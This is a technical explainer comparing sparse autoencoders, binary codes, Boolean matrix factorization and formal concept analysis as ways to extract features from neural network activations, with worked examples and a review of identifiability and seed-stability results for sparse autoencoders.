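# Binary and Boolean factorizations compared with sparse autoencoders for finding features in neural networks

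## Four ways to break a network's activations into features

A layer of a neural network computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each image or token of text (a word or part of a word). Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers stand for, often by splitting activations into features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog.

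Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a prominent tool for finding features, rebuild each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, each with a graded strength. The other three methods treat a feature as either on or off. Binary codes keep the learned directions but allow only the strengths 0 and 1. Boolean matrix factorization (BMF) and formal concept analysis (FCA), both older than large language models, start from a table of zeros and ones and look for blocks of ones in it. It is not obvious in advance which approach suits a neural network. Networks add real numbers, which favours the SAE, but many properties people care about, such as whether a text is in French, seem to have yes-or-no answers.

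### Features, directions and superposition

The simplest guess would be that each neuron, meaning each single entry of the activation, stands for one feature. This mostly fails. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A better guess is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which may run across many neurons at once. Bricken and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, write the idea as

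x ≈ μ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, μ is a fixed offset (the bias), dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input. The linear representation hypothesis is that activations in trained networks have this form, with each fᵢ corresponding to an interpretable property.

A space with m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. Overlap causes interference, because reading along one direction also picks up part of every active feature that overlaps it. This interference can be small if only a few features are active at a time. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt a definition that requires every feature in the set to overlap at least one other,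 and a single decoder to be able to recover all of them to within a stated tolerance.

Their smallest example stores two features in one dimension. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, and the network stores only the difference h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder reads the positive part of h as f₁ and the positive part of −h as f₂. It is right whenever at most one feature is on. When both are on, h is 0, and the decoder cannot tell this case from neither being on. That happens with probability p², so it hardly matters for rare features. When p is 1 percent, the decoder accounts for about 99 percent of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder accounts for half, however rare the features are. The two features here are either on or off, but their directions are real numbers with opposite signs, so they can cancel, which BMF cannot express.

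The definition of superposition refers to directions rather than neurons because polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. If two features lie on two separate neurons, rotating the space by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reserves "feature" for a ground-truth concept that the model works with, and uses "latent" for a direction that an SAE has learned, which may or may not encode such a concept. This distinction matters when comparing methods because they produce latents or factors, and we have to find out whether these match features. There may not always be a definite answer. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

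### One notation for four methods

The activations for n tokens form a matrix X, with one row per token and one column per unit. All four methods describe this data with two other matrices, a code Z and a dictionary D, which need not be smaller than X. D has one row per dictionary entry. Z has one row per token, showing which dictionary entries are used to describe that token and how strongly. BMF and FCA apply to a 0/1 table T, which the researcher must first make from X.

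| Method | Data | Code Z | Dictionary D | Rule for rebuilding the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | X, real numbers | zero or positive, mostly zero | real numbers | μ + ZD |
| Binary code | X, real numbers | 0 or 1 | real numbers | μ + ZD |
| Boolean matrix factorization | T, 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | min(1, ZD) |
| Formal concept analysis | T, 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | min(1, ZD), with every maximal block listed |

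### Sparse autoencoders and binary codes

An SAE is a small neural network with one hidden layer. Its encoder computes the code for an activation x, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(W(x − μ) + e)

x̂ = μ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zᵣdᵣ

W and e are learned weights and biases, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zᵣ).

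The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which pushes most of the code to zero, and λ sets its weight. Because the penalty grows with the size of each strength, it also shrinks the strengths that remain nonzero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage by using a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly.

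An SAE usually has more latents than its input has dimensions, often far more. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. Finding the sparsest code for a given dictionary is hard in general, and an SAE's one-step encoder only approximates that code. Bricken and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, because an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own layers, while a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

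The SAE assumes that features add up, that few of them are active at once, and that each has a fixed direction along which its strength can vary. Binary codes drop the variation in strength, so each feature is either on or off. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) add a step after TopK that replaces every positive value with 1. This step function is flat almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent can't learn through it. They therefore use a straight-through estimator, which keeps the hard step in the forward pass but uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve in the backward pass. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) also reduces each hidden unit to one bit, but controls the code through its entropy.

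One reason to restrict a code to 0s and 1s is that activation strengths can be hard to interpret. Many SAE latents make sense to a human reader only where they fire strongly, and Quirke and colleagues cite a general concern that uninterpretable information is hidden in the exact strength of each active latent. A binary code removes that information but makes the model much more rigid. Each dictionary vector has to set a length as well as a direction, and a feature contributes exactly the same vector every time it appears. With exactly k of r entries on, the decoder can produce only as many different outputs as there are ways to choose k entries from r, while an SAE can vary its output continuously along each chosen direction.

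A binary code can still represent graded information. Two binary entries whose vectors point the same way, with lengths 1 and 2, can together express the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, but then neither entry has a simple meaning. If the network does encode how strongly a feature is present, a binary code will tend to use extra entries to represent that strength.

### Boolean matrix factorization and formal concept analysis

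BMF takes a 0/1 table T and looks for a 0/1 code Z and a 0/1 dictionary D, which it combines with a logical rule. The rebuilt table has a 1 for token t and unit j if at least one factor both applies to t and contains j. Kolomvakis, Bobille and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms for Boolean Matrix Factorization using Integer Programming and Heuristics*, point out that this is the same as multiplying the matrices normally and replacing every entry above 1 with 1, written min(1, ZD). The error is the number of cells where the rebuilt table and T differ. The Boolean rank of T is the smallest number of factors that can rebuild it with zero error.

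BMF covers the ones in the table with rectangles of ones, which may overlap. Each rectangle is a factor that pairs a set of tokens with a set of units (the rows and columns need not be next to each other). Kolomvakis and colleagues illustrate this with a table of 101 animals and 17 characteristics. Their three factors group the bass and the seahorse as aquatic egg-layers, the chicken and the ostrich as birds, and the bear and the gorilla as hairy animals that give milk. The logical rule allows laying eggs to belong to both the aquatic factor and the bird factor.

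The OR rule fits some subjects very well. In *Bayesian Boolean Matrix Factorisation*, Rukat, Holmes and colleagues (2017) apply it to gene expression, reasoning that a cell expresses a gene if one or more of the relevant biological processes are active. It is less clear how well the rule fits a neural network. Two features that both push a neuron upward produce a larger value than either alone, and OR discards the difference. OR also cannot subtract, so if one factor puts a 1 where the table has a 0, no other factor can remove it. Miettinen and Neumann (2020) emphasize this limitation in *Recent Developments in Boolean Matrix Factorization* because it shapes how the algorithms work. In a real-valued dictionary, features routinely cancel each other, as in the one-dimensional example of superposition.

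FCA starts from the same kind of table, under the name of a formal context, with objects as rows and attributes as columns. For a network the objects are tokens and the attributes are units or latents. Belohlavek and Trnecka (2013), in *From-Below Approximations in Boolean Matrix Factorization*, give the two derivation maps on which everything else depends:

- For a set A of tokens, A↑ is the set of all units that are on for every token in A.
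- For a set M of units, M↓ is the set of all tokens for which every unit in M is on.

A formal concept is a pair (A, M) with A↑ = M and M↓ = A. The tokens in A share exactly the units in M, and no token outside A has all of those units. As a rectangle, a formal concept is a block of ones that cannot grow in either direction without including a zero. FCA calls A the extent and M the intent. Adding tokens to a set never increases the number of units they share, so larger extents go with smaller intents. This orders the concepts from specific ones, with few tokens and many units, to general ones, with many tokens and few units. The order is a lattice, as defined in *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (Mwafise, 2024), because any two concepts have a unique closest concept above both and a unique closest one below both.

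BMF and FCA both use rectangles in the table. BMF selects a limited number of them and accepts errors if that reduces the number of factors. FCA lists every maximal rectangle and the relations among them. Its output may be far longer than a person would want to read, but it includes a hierarchy, which the other methods do not provide.

### Turning activations into a table of zeros and ones

Activations are real numbers, so anyone who wants to use BMF or FCA has to choose a threshold for converting them to 0s and 1s. A simple choice is zero, so that every positive value becomes 1 and every other value becomes 0. This is natural for a layer that ends in a ReLU, where an inactive neuron has a value of exactly zero. In a layer that also has negative values, this threshold discards whatever they encode, unless the researcher adds a second column for them.

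Another option is to set each unit's threshold at a quantile, for example by recording a 1 whenever its activation is in the top tenth of its values across the tokens. Every column then has the same share of ones, which keeps rarely firing units from disappearing and always-on units from dominating the table. But the researcher then chooses the table's density, and real differences in how often units fire are lost. Thresholds are just as arbitrary in work outside neural networks. Rukat and colleagues split film ratings at the overall mean, and *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) splits a similar table at a rating of 3.

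The sign and quantile rules both depend on the axes of the activation space. In the earlier example of two features on two neurons, each with strength 1, an input with only the first feature gives the row 10, an input with only the second gives 01, and an input with both gives 11. After the 45-degree rotation, the sign rule gives 11, 01 and 01, so the table no longer distinguishes the second feature alone from the two together. An SAE does not have this problem, because its encoder and dictionary can rotate with the data and fit it equally well. Since neurons are often polysemantic, there is little reason to expect features to line up with the neuron axes.

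The remaining choice is to train an SAE first and use its support, meaning the set of latents that are nonzero on each input. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) build their formal context this way in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, with a 1 wherever a latent is active. The table then no longer depends on the neuron axes, but it includes every mistake the SAE made. With a TopK encoder, a latent can have a positive score and still count as off because k others scored higher, so each column of the table depends on the other latents' scores as well as its own latent's. Zhang and colleagues call this rank interference. The more fundamental limitation is that BMF or FCA on SAE support is a second stage added to an SAE, so its successes are little evidence of how the discrete methods would do in the SAE's place.

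Wagala, Samur and Parmigiani (2026), in *A Bayesian Boolean Matrix Factorization with Application to Copy Number Analysis*, mention an argument from earlier work on gene expression that converting continuous data to discrete values need not lose information and can make the result more robust to noise. Whether this holds for thresholding a network's activations is an empirical question that depends on how much a feature's strength matters to the later layers.

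FCA can also use graded values instead of on/off ones. Belohlavek and Vychodil (2009), in *Factor Analysis of Incidence Data via Novel Decomposition of Matrices*, extend formal concepts to graded tables. They put the results of the top five decathletes at the 2004 Olympics on a five-step scale from 0 to 1 and recovered the table exactly from seven graded concepts. The graded version combines factors by taking their maximum, while an SAE adds them. This is a deeper difference between FCA and SAEs than the use of on/off values.

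### A table small enough to check by hand

Suppose thresholding has produced the following table for three tokens and three units.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| t2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| t3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As a real matrix, the table has determinant −1, so its real rank is 3 and two real factors cannot reproduce it exactly. Its Boolean rank is 2. The factors ({t1, t2}, {a, b}) and ({t2, t3}, {b, c}) together cover every 1 and no 0. One factor is not enough, because any rectangle that contains the 1s at (t1, a) and (t3, c) also contains the 0 at (t1, c). Parnas (2026), in *Mathematical and computational perspectives on the Boolean and binary rank*, uses this table to show how the ranks can differ.

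The gap comes from the cell (t2, b), where the factors overlap. The code has the rows 10, 11 and 01, and the dictionary has the rows 110 and 011. Ordinary multiplication gives

t1: 1 1 0

t2: 1 **2** 1

t3: 0 1 1

and the Boolean rule turns the 2 into a 1. (Arithmetic with exclusive OR, another option for binary data, would make it a 0.) If someone insists on 0/1 factors and ordinary addition, the rectangles must not overlap, and Parnas shows that this takes three of them: {t1, t2} with {a, b}, then {t3} with {b, c}, then {t2} with {c}. The pattern "b and c together", which t2 and t3 plainly share, has come apart into pieces that no longer mean much.

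For FCA, start with unit a. The tokens that have it are t1 and t2, and those two tokens share a and b, so ({t1, t2}, {a, b}) is a formal concept. Starting with c gives ({t2, t3}, {b, c}) in the same way. Unit b is on for all three tokens, and it is the only unit they all share. All three units together are on only for t2. This exhausts the possibilities, and the table has four formal concepts:

| Extent (tokens) | Intent (units) | Place in the lattice |
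|---|---|---|
| t1, t2, t3 | b | top |
| t1, t2 | a, b | middle |
| t2, t3 | b, c | middle |
| t2 | a, b, c | bottom |

The two concepts in the middle of the diamond-shaped lattice are the two BMF factors. The lattice also shows that in these data neither a nor c occurs without b.

An additive model can need fewer directions here than the real rank, because SAEs and binary codes also have an offset μ. With μ = (0, 1, 0) and the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the codes 10, 11 and 01 rebuild all three rows exactly. These are the same codes as in the BMF solution, but the dictionary differs because unit b has moved into the offset, leaving a single unit in each direction.

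A second exact solution with two directions has μ = (1, 1, 1), directions (0, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 0), and codes 10, 00 and 01. The features now mean "c is missing" and "a is missing", so the two solutions describe the tokens in different terms. A ReLU encoder can produce either one. The second has a lower SAE loss because its strengths sum to 2 across the three tokens, compared with 4 for the first.

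BMF has only one exact two-factor solution for this table. The rectangle that covers (t1, a) must also cover (t1, b) and (t2, a), because the other rectangle contains (t3, c) and would include a zero if it were extended to either cell. This determines the first rectangle and, by symmetry, the second. Larger tables often have several equally good Boolean factorizations, but this example shows that the choice of arithmetic can change which features are found even when the data and the number of factors stay the same.

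### Formal concepts are enough for an exact factorization

Two theorems by Belohlavek and Vychodil explain why both BMF factors appeared in the list of formal concepts. The first is that every 0/1 table equals the Boolean product built from some set of its formal concepts. The second, usually called the optimality theorem, is that if a table has an exact Boolean factorization with k factors, it has one with at most k factors in which every factor is a formal concept.

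The proof starts with any exact factorization into k factors. Each factor is a rectangle that contains only ones, because other factors can't remove a misplaced 1. We can extend each rectangle by adding tokens and units until any further addition would include a zero. The rectangle is then maximal, which makes it a formal concept. The extended rectangles still cover all the ones in the table and none of the zeros, so they reproduce it exactly. If two of them have become identical, we can drop one and use fewer factors.

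So a search for the best exact factorization only needs to consider rectangles that are formal concepts. Several BMF algorithms work this way. GreConD, as Wagala and colleagues describe it, repeatedly picks the concept that covers the most ones still uncovered. On the small table, it would first pick ({t1, t2}, {a, b}) or its mirror image, because each covers four ones while the top and bottom concepts cover three each. It would then pick the other middle concept and stop.

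The theorem has limits that matter for noisy data. Belohlavek and Trnecka extend it to approximate factorizations, but only to those that never put a 1 where the table has a 0. Suppose 100 latents are all active on 100 tokens, except that one latent is inactive on one token. A BMF algorithm that tolerates errors can describe this block with one factor and one wrong cell. FCA cannot, because its concepts can't contain zeros, so an exact cover needs two large overlapping concepts for what is really one pattern. When inactive cells are scattered at random across a big table, the number of concepts can grow very quickly. Exact factorization is rarely the goal anyway. Miettinen and Neumann note that Boolean rank is not robust to noise and that many real-world tables have almost full rank.

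### What would make one method better

Reconstruction error alone cannot show which method finds features better. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its latents densely through the space, but a researcher would learn nothing from it. Reconstruction error is also not on a common scale, since it is squared distance in activation space for SAEs and binary codes but the number of wrong cells in a table for BMF. The comparison therefore needs other tests, and three of them cover most of what people want from a feature.

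**Uniqueness.** A method meets this criterion if the data and the method's assumptions allow only one solution, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering the factors. Statisticians call this identifiability. Without it, a researcher who finds a "c is missing" latent cannot tell whether the network represents that property or the training run just happened to produce that latent. Shi and colleagues stress that good decoding does not establish uniqueness, because a feature's value may be readable from the activations while its direction remains undetermined. FCA meets the criterion in a narrow sense, since a table has exactly one set of formal concepts, but the threshold used to produce the table is still a free choice.

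**Tractability.** A method also has to be able to find a solution on data with millions of tokens and thousands of units. The methods differ sharply in difficulty, even for computing a matrix's rank. Gaussian elimination computes the real rank quickly, but computing the Boolean rank is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every matrix.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the recovered features match what the network uses in its computation. An experimenter can test it by replacing the real activation with the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the network predicts the next token. They can also switch one feature off or turn it up and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. Interpretability is how well people can understand the features. In the usual procedure, which Quirke and colleagues follow, a language model reads passages where a feature fires and writes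 a short description. A language model then predicts from the description alone where the feature fires in other passages, and the accuracy of those predictions is the interpretability score.

Latents should be judged both on whether they can be described and on whether they reproduce the network's behaviour, because either is easy to achieve without the other. A latent may have a perfect description but play no part in the network's computation, and a set of latents may reproduce the network's behaviour even though each one fires on an incomprehensible mixture of inputs. The usual interpretability score also checks only whether a latent fires, not how strongly. It therefore doesn't measure whether an SAE's activation strengths, which a binary code lacks, are informative, except indirectly through passages where the latent fires weakly.

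The substitution test is hard to apply to BMF and FCA because they output a table of zeros and ones, which the network cannot use directly in place of its activations. If the table records which SAE latents are active, the SAE's dictionary can supply the directions, but the experimenter still has to choose a strength for each active latent. If the table came from the signs or quantiles of neurons, the experimenter has to build a separate map back to activation space, and a poor result could then be due to the map rather than the factorization.

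## When sparse autoencoders recover a unique set of features

An unconstrained factorization of a real matrix is never unique. If the activations satisfy X = ZD and R is any invertible matrix, then ZR and R⁻¹D reproduce X just as well. For instance, rotating two latents into each other changes what both respond to but not the reconstruction error. Requiring the strengths in Z to be zero or positive removes some of this freedom, and restricting them to 0 and 1 removes most of it, but an SAE relies mainly on sparsity for this. Mixing two latents usually increases the number of nonzero entries in the code, so a limit on the number of active latents can rule the mixture out.

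An SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so different combinations of features can produce the same activation even when the dictionary is known. For example, the unit directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.5, 0.866) and d₃ = (−0.5, 0.866) satisfy d₁ + d₃ = d₂, so an activation equal to d₂ could mean that feature 2 is present or that features 1 and 3 are present together. We can conclude that it is feature 2 only if at most one feature is allowed to be active.

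### Spark, coherence and restricted isometry

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. If the spark is greater than 2k, each activation has at most one code with k or fewer nonzero entries. If two such codes produce the same activation, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and produces a zero activation. With this spark, that can only happen if the difference is zero, so the two codes are the same. The three directions above have a spark of 3, so their codes are unique for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

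Computing the spark is NP-hard, so researchers often check the coherence c instead, which is the largest absolute overlap |⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩| between two different unit-length entries. Codes with k active entries are unique if c(2k − 1) < 1, because any 2k entries are then linearly independent. In the matrix of overlaps among these entries, each diagonal value is 1 and the absolute values of the other numbers in its row add up to less than 1, which makes the matrix invertible.

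For the three directions, c = 0.5. The dictionary passes at k = 1, where c(2k − 1) is 0.5, but fails at k = 2, where it is 1.5. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the looser condition c(k − 1) < 1. This condition can't guarantee uniqueness, because the same dictionary satisfies it at k = 2 even though d₂ has two codes.

Coherence is a very conservative test for large dictionaries. Consider 4,096 random unit directions in 768 dimensions. Any 768 of them are independent with probability 1, so the spark is 769 and exact codes are unique up to k = 384. But the largest overlap among the 8.4 million pairs is about 0.19, which guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 3. Even if the directions were chosen carefully, the Welch bound implies that some pair must overlap by at least 0.033. The coherence test therefore cannot guarantee uniqueness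 beyond k = 15 at this size, while an SAE with these dimensions may well use 40 active latents.

The spark has the opposite weakness, since it only concerns exact equality and real SAEs always leave some error. The restricted isometry property (RIP) deals with error directly. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zᵣdᵣ‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z. Suppose this holds for all codes with 2k nonzero entries and some δ below 1. Then two codes with k active entries whose activations are a distance e apart can differ by at most e/√(1 − δ), so a small error in the activation causes only a limited error in the code. The difficulty is that checking the property exhaustively means going through every combination of entries, which is hopeless for a large dictionary.

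### When the dictionary is also unknown

An SAE has to learn both the dictionary and the codes, which requires data with enough variety. If two features always occur together with proportional strengths, only their combined direction is visible, so no method can separate them.

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem from the older literature on dictionary learning. For a dictionary of r entries, some set of k·C(r, k)² codes determines the dictionary, where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from r. If two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and exactly reproduce the activations generated from those codes, using k active entries for each activation, they must be the same up to the order and scale of their entries. Song and colleagues argue that training moves a TopK SAE towards meeting the theorem's requirements, because it fixes the number of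 active latents and minimizes the error.

For 4,096 entries and k = 40, that number of codes has nearly 200 digits. That many codes is sufficient, but far fewer can be enough. In a toy problem with 16 true directions in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 codes, but Song and colleagues trained on only 50,000 samples. Their TopK SAE reached a mean cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true directions, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE with an L1 penalty.

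That theorem compares dictionaries with the same r and k. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) let both vary. They assume that an exact sparse dictionary exists, that it satisfies the lower half of the RIP inequality, and that every combination of k features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Any smaller dictionary that still reproduces everything exactly must then use at least 2k entries on some input. They illustrate this with someone who usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree" for both. To describe a tree alone, this person needs a second word meaning "no sidewalk", so the invented vocabulary saves no words. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that, because trained SAEs vary so much, one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the premise.

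### Agreement between training runs as a definition

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, two independent training runs produce dictionaries that differ by at most a small tolerance ε_D and codes that differ by at most ε_z, after reordering the latents and flipping signs where needed. They chose to compare runs with each other rather than with the network's true features because nobody can observe those features.

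The definition covers the codes as well as the dictionary, and they prove that this matters. They construct a dictionary for which, given any continuous encoder with k active latents, another encoder reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. For example, a version with k = 2 contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and two unit vectors in the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two entries at strength 1, and also of the last two at strength 0.745. Two runs could therefore learn the same dictionary but identify different features in the same input.

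This is an existence result that uses an extreme dictionary. All the dictionary's entries lie in a k-dimensional space, so it violates the spark condition. The theorem shows that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, but it does not show that trained SAEs have this instability.

To get a positive result, Nelson and colleagues relax RIP to an approximate form that only has to hold where data occur. They combine the latents active on one input with those active on another, and require the inequality for codes using that combined set. This condition is much easier to measure than RIP. For a set S of unit-length entries, they compute the average squared deviation from 1 of the eigenvalues of the overlap matrix. This equals the sum of all squared overlaps between different entries, divided by the size of S. They can also add this quantity to the training loss as a penalty.

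Their main theorem applies to two SAEs that both satisfy the approximate condition and have low reconstruction error on every input. The supports must be varied enough that, for each latent, some pair of supports shares only that latent, and the strengths within a support must vary in all k directions. Under these assumptions, the two dictionaries and the two sets of codes nearly match, and the mismatch goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. While checking the proof in the proof assistant Lean, Nelson and colleagues found their original assumption about varied strengths too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

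The theorem gives little direct reassurance about real SAEs. The error it permits shrinks as the number of possible supports grows, and with 4,096 latents and k = 40 there are about 10⁹⁶ of them. Its practical value is in suggesting what to change, and Nelson and colleagues tried three changes to a TopK SAE, adding them one at a time:

- AbsTopK keeps the k strengths with the largest absolute values, so a latent can be negative. An ordinary SAE often spends two latents on a direction and its opposite.
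- iSAE, for "identifiable SAE", adds the overlap penalty.
- iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps.

The tests used synthetic data with 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, and activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. In the table, support overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching latents across runs. Matched cosine is the mean absolute cosine similarity of the paired dictionary entries.

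| SAE | Synthetic error | Synthetic support overlap | Pythia error | Pythia support overlap | Pythia matched cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

On the synthetic data, the full model is almost perfectly stable. Intermediate results show that the SAE's encoder had been causing instability by failing to find codes that its own dictionary allowed. Two AbsTopK runs already had a matched cosine of 0.935 between their dictionaries, but the supports of their codes overlapped by less than half. When Nelson and colleagues kept the dictionaries and computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower algorithm that selects entries one by one, the overlap rose to 0.914.

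On Pythia, AbsTopK is the most stable variant but reconstructs worse than plain TopK, while iSAE-ME reconstructs best but has the least stable supports and dictionary. The whole gain in support overlap comes from allowing negative strengths, and adding the penalty reverses part of it. iSAE-ME does improve on TopK in one other measure, the size of the differences between matched codes (0.297 against 0.492). Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the main remaining obstacle.

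### How much changes with the random seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that SAE features depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random initial weights differed. Because latents have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They paired the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

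By this standard the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30 percent. The share of a run's latents that appeared in no other run fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and was still about 35 percent with nine seeds. The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the number active at once, and rose with longer training.

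Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 at predicting when it fired, but its average similarity to its counterpart in the other run was only 0.10. A high interpretability score therefore does not mean that a second run would find the same latent.

Song and colleagues, studying the same language model, are much more optimistic. They report a mean matched cosine of 0.80 for TopK SAEs and argue that the right choices can make SAEs consistent. Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures. If 60 percent of latents matched perfectly and the other 40 percent had a similarity of 0.5, the mean would be 0.80, but only 60 percent would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also compare only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose require the encoders to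 agree too.

The set-ups also differ. Song and colleagues used half as many latents and a different site in the network, and for each type of SAE they selected the hyperparameters that gave the highest consistency. Their 0.80 is best read as what a researcher can get by tuning for agreement. The plain TopK SAE of Nelson and colleagues helps relate the two papers' results. On Pythia-160M its matched cosine was 0.813 but its supports overlapped by only 0.398, so two runs can have similar dictionaries on average and still describe a given token quite differently.

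Paulo and Belrose found SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues found the opposite. Separate tuning of each type may explain the difference. Song and colleagues also observe that their L1 SAEs had many latents that rarely fire, which lowers their average similarity. In their TopK SAE, the average similarity rises from 0.514 for the rarest latents to 0.964 for the most frequent.

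More training data improves agreement between SAEs, but agreement improves more slowly than reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE type on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features was 2 percent at 5 million tokens and 29 percent at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. They also prove that the features must converge as data grow, but the proof assumes that the training objective has a single best set of features and that training finds it, and more data alone guarantees neither.

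The number of active latents, k, can matter even more. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64 percent of features are stable at k = 64, 56 percent at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. This fits Song and colleagues' explanation that when k is larger than an SAE needs, several selections of latents reconstruct an activation about equally well.

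Some of the instability looks like the rotation problem on a smaller scale. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that latents that change between seeds still span similar subspaces. In a synthetic test, the SAEs recovered the subspace of low-rank true features, but individual latents did not align with those features.

### What the training objective imposes

A perfectly optimized SAE could still miss the true features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse a simplified SAE with no offset or L1 penalty and with the same weights in the encoder and decoder. When features share dimensions in simple symmetric arrangements, one optimal solution is to use the true feature directions as the weights, but the SAE can still get their strengths wrong. In one of their examples, three features 120 degrees apart in a plane have strengths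 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

Part of that loss happens before the SAE is involved. The three directions sum to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation as the original values, and no method could recover those values from it. The SAE adds further error by outputting 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.4 and 0.2.

Cui and colleagues prove that the simplified SAE recovers the true features in the limit where each feature is almost always off. In that limit, almost every input that activates any feature activates only one, so features don't interfere with each other. The recovery is unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. The theorem also assumes that no two feature directions have a positive dot product, which allows at most 2m features in a space with m dimensions. It therefore doesn't cover the paper's synthetic test, which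 uses 200 features in 20 dimensions. The test still supports the general trend, since each latent responded to fewer true features as the data became sparser.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition that any dictionary must satisfy if it minimizes squared error plus an L1 penalty. The derivation assumes unit-length entries and an encoder that always finds the best code, but it assumes nothing about how the data arose. For two latents at an angle θ, the condition applies to the second latent's strengths after they are shifted to average zero and rescaled so that the lowest is −1. Over the inputs where the first latent is off, the range of these values must include −cos θ. Otherwise, a small change to the code would lower the loss.

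Independent sparse features easily satisfy the condition, because each one takes its whole range of values while the other is off. The condition fails for hierarchical features, such as a first latent for "dog" and a second for "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the range of "labrador" shrinks to the single value −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two directions must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a distinct latent that fires only while another is active.

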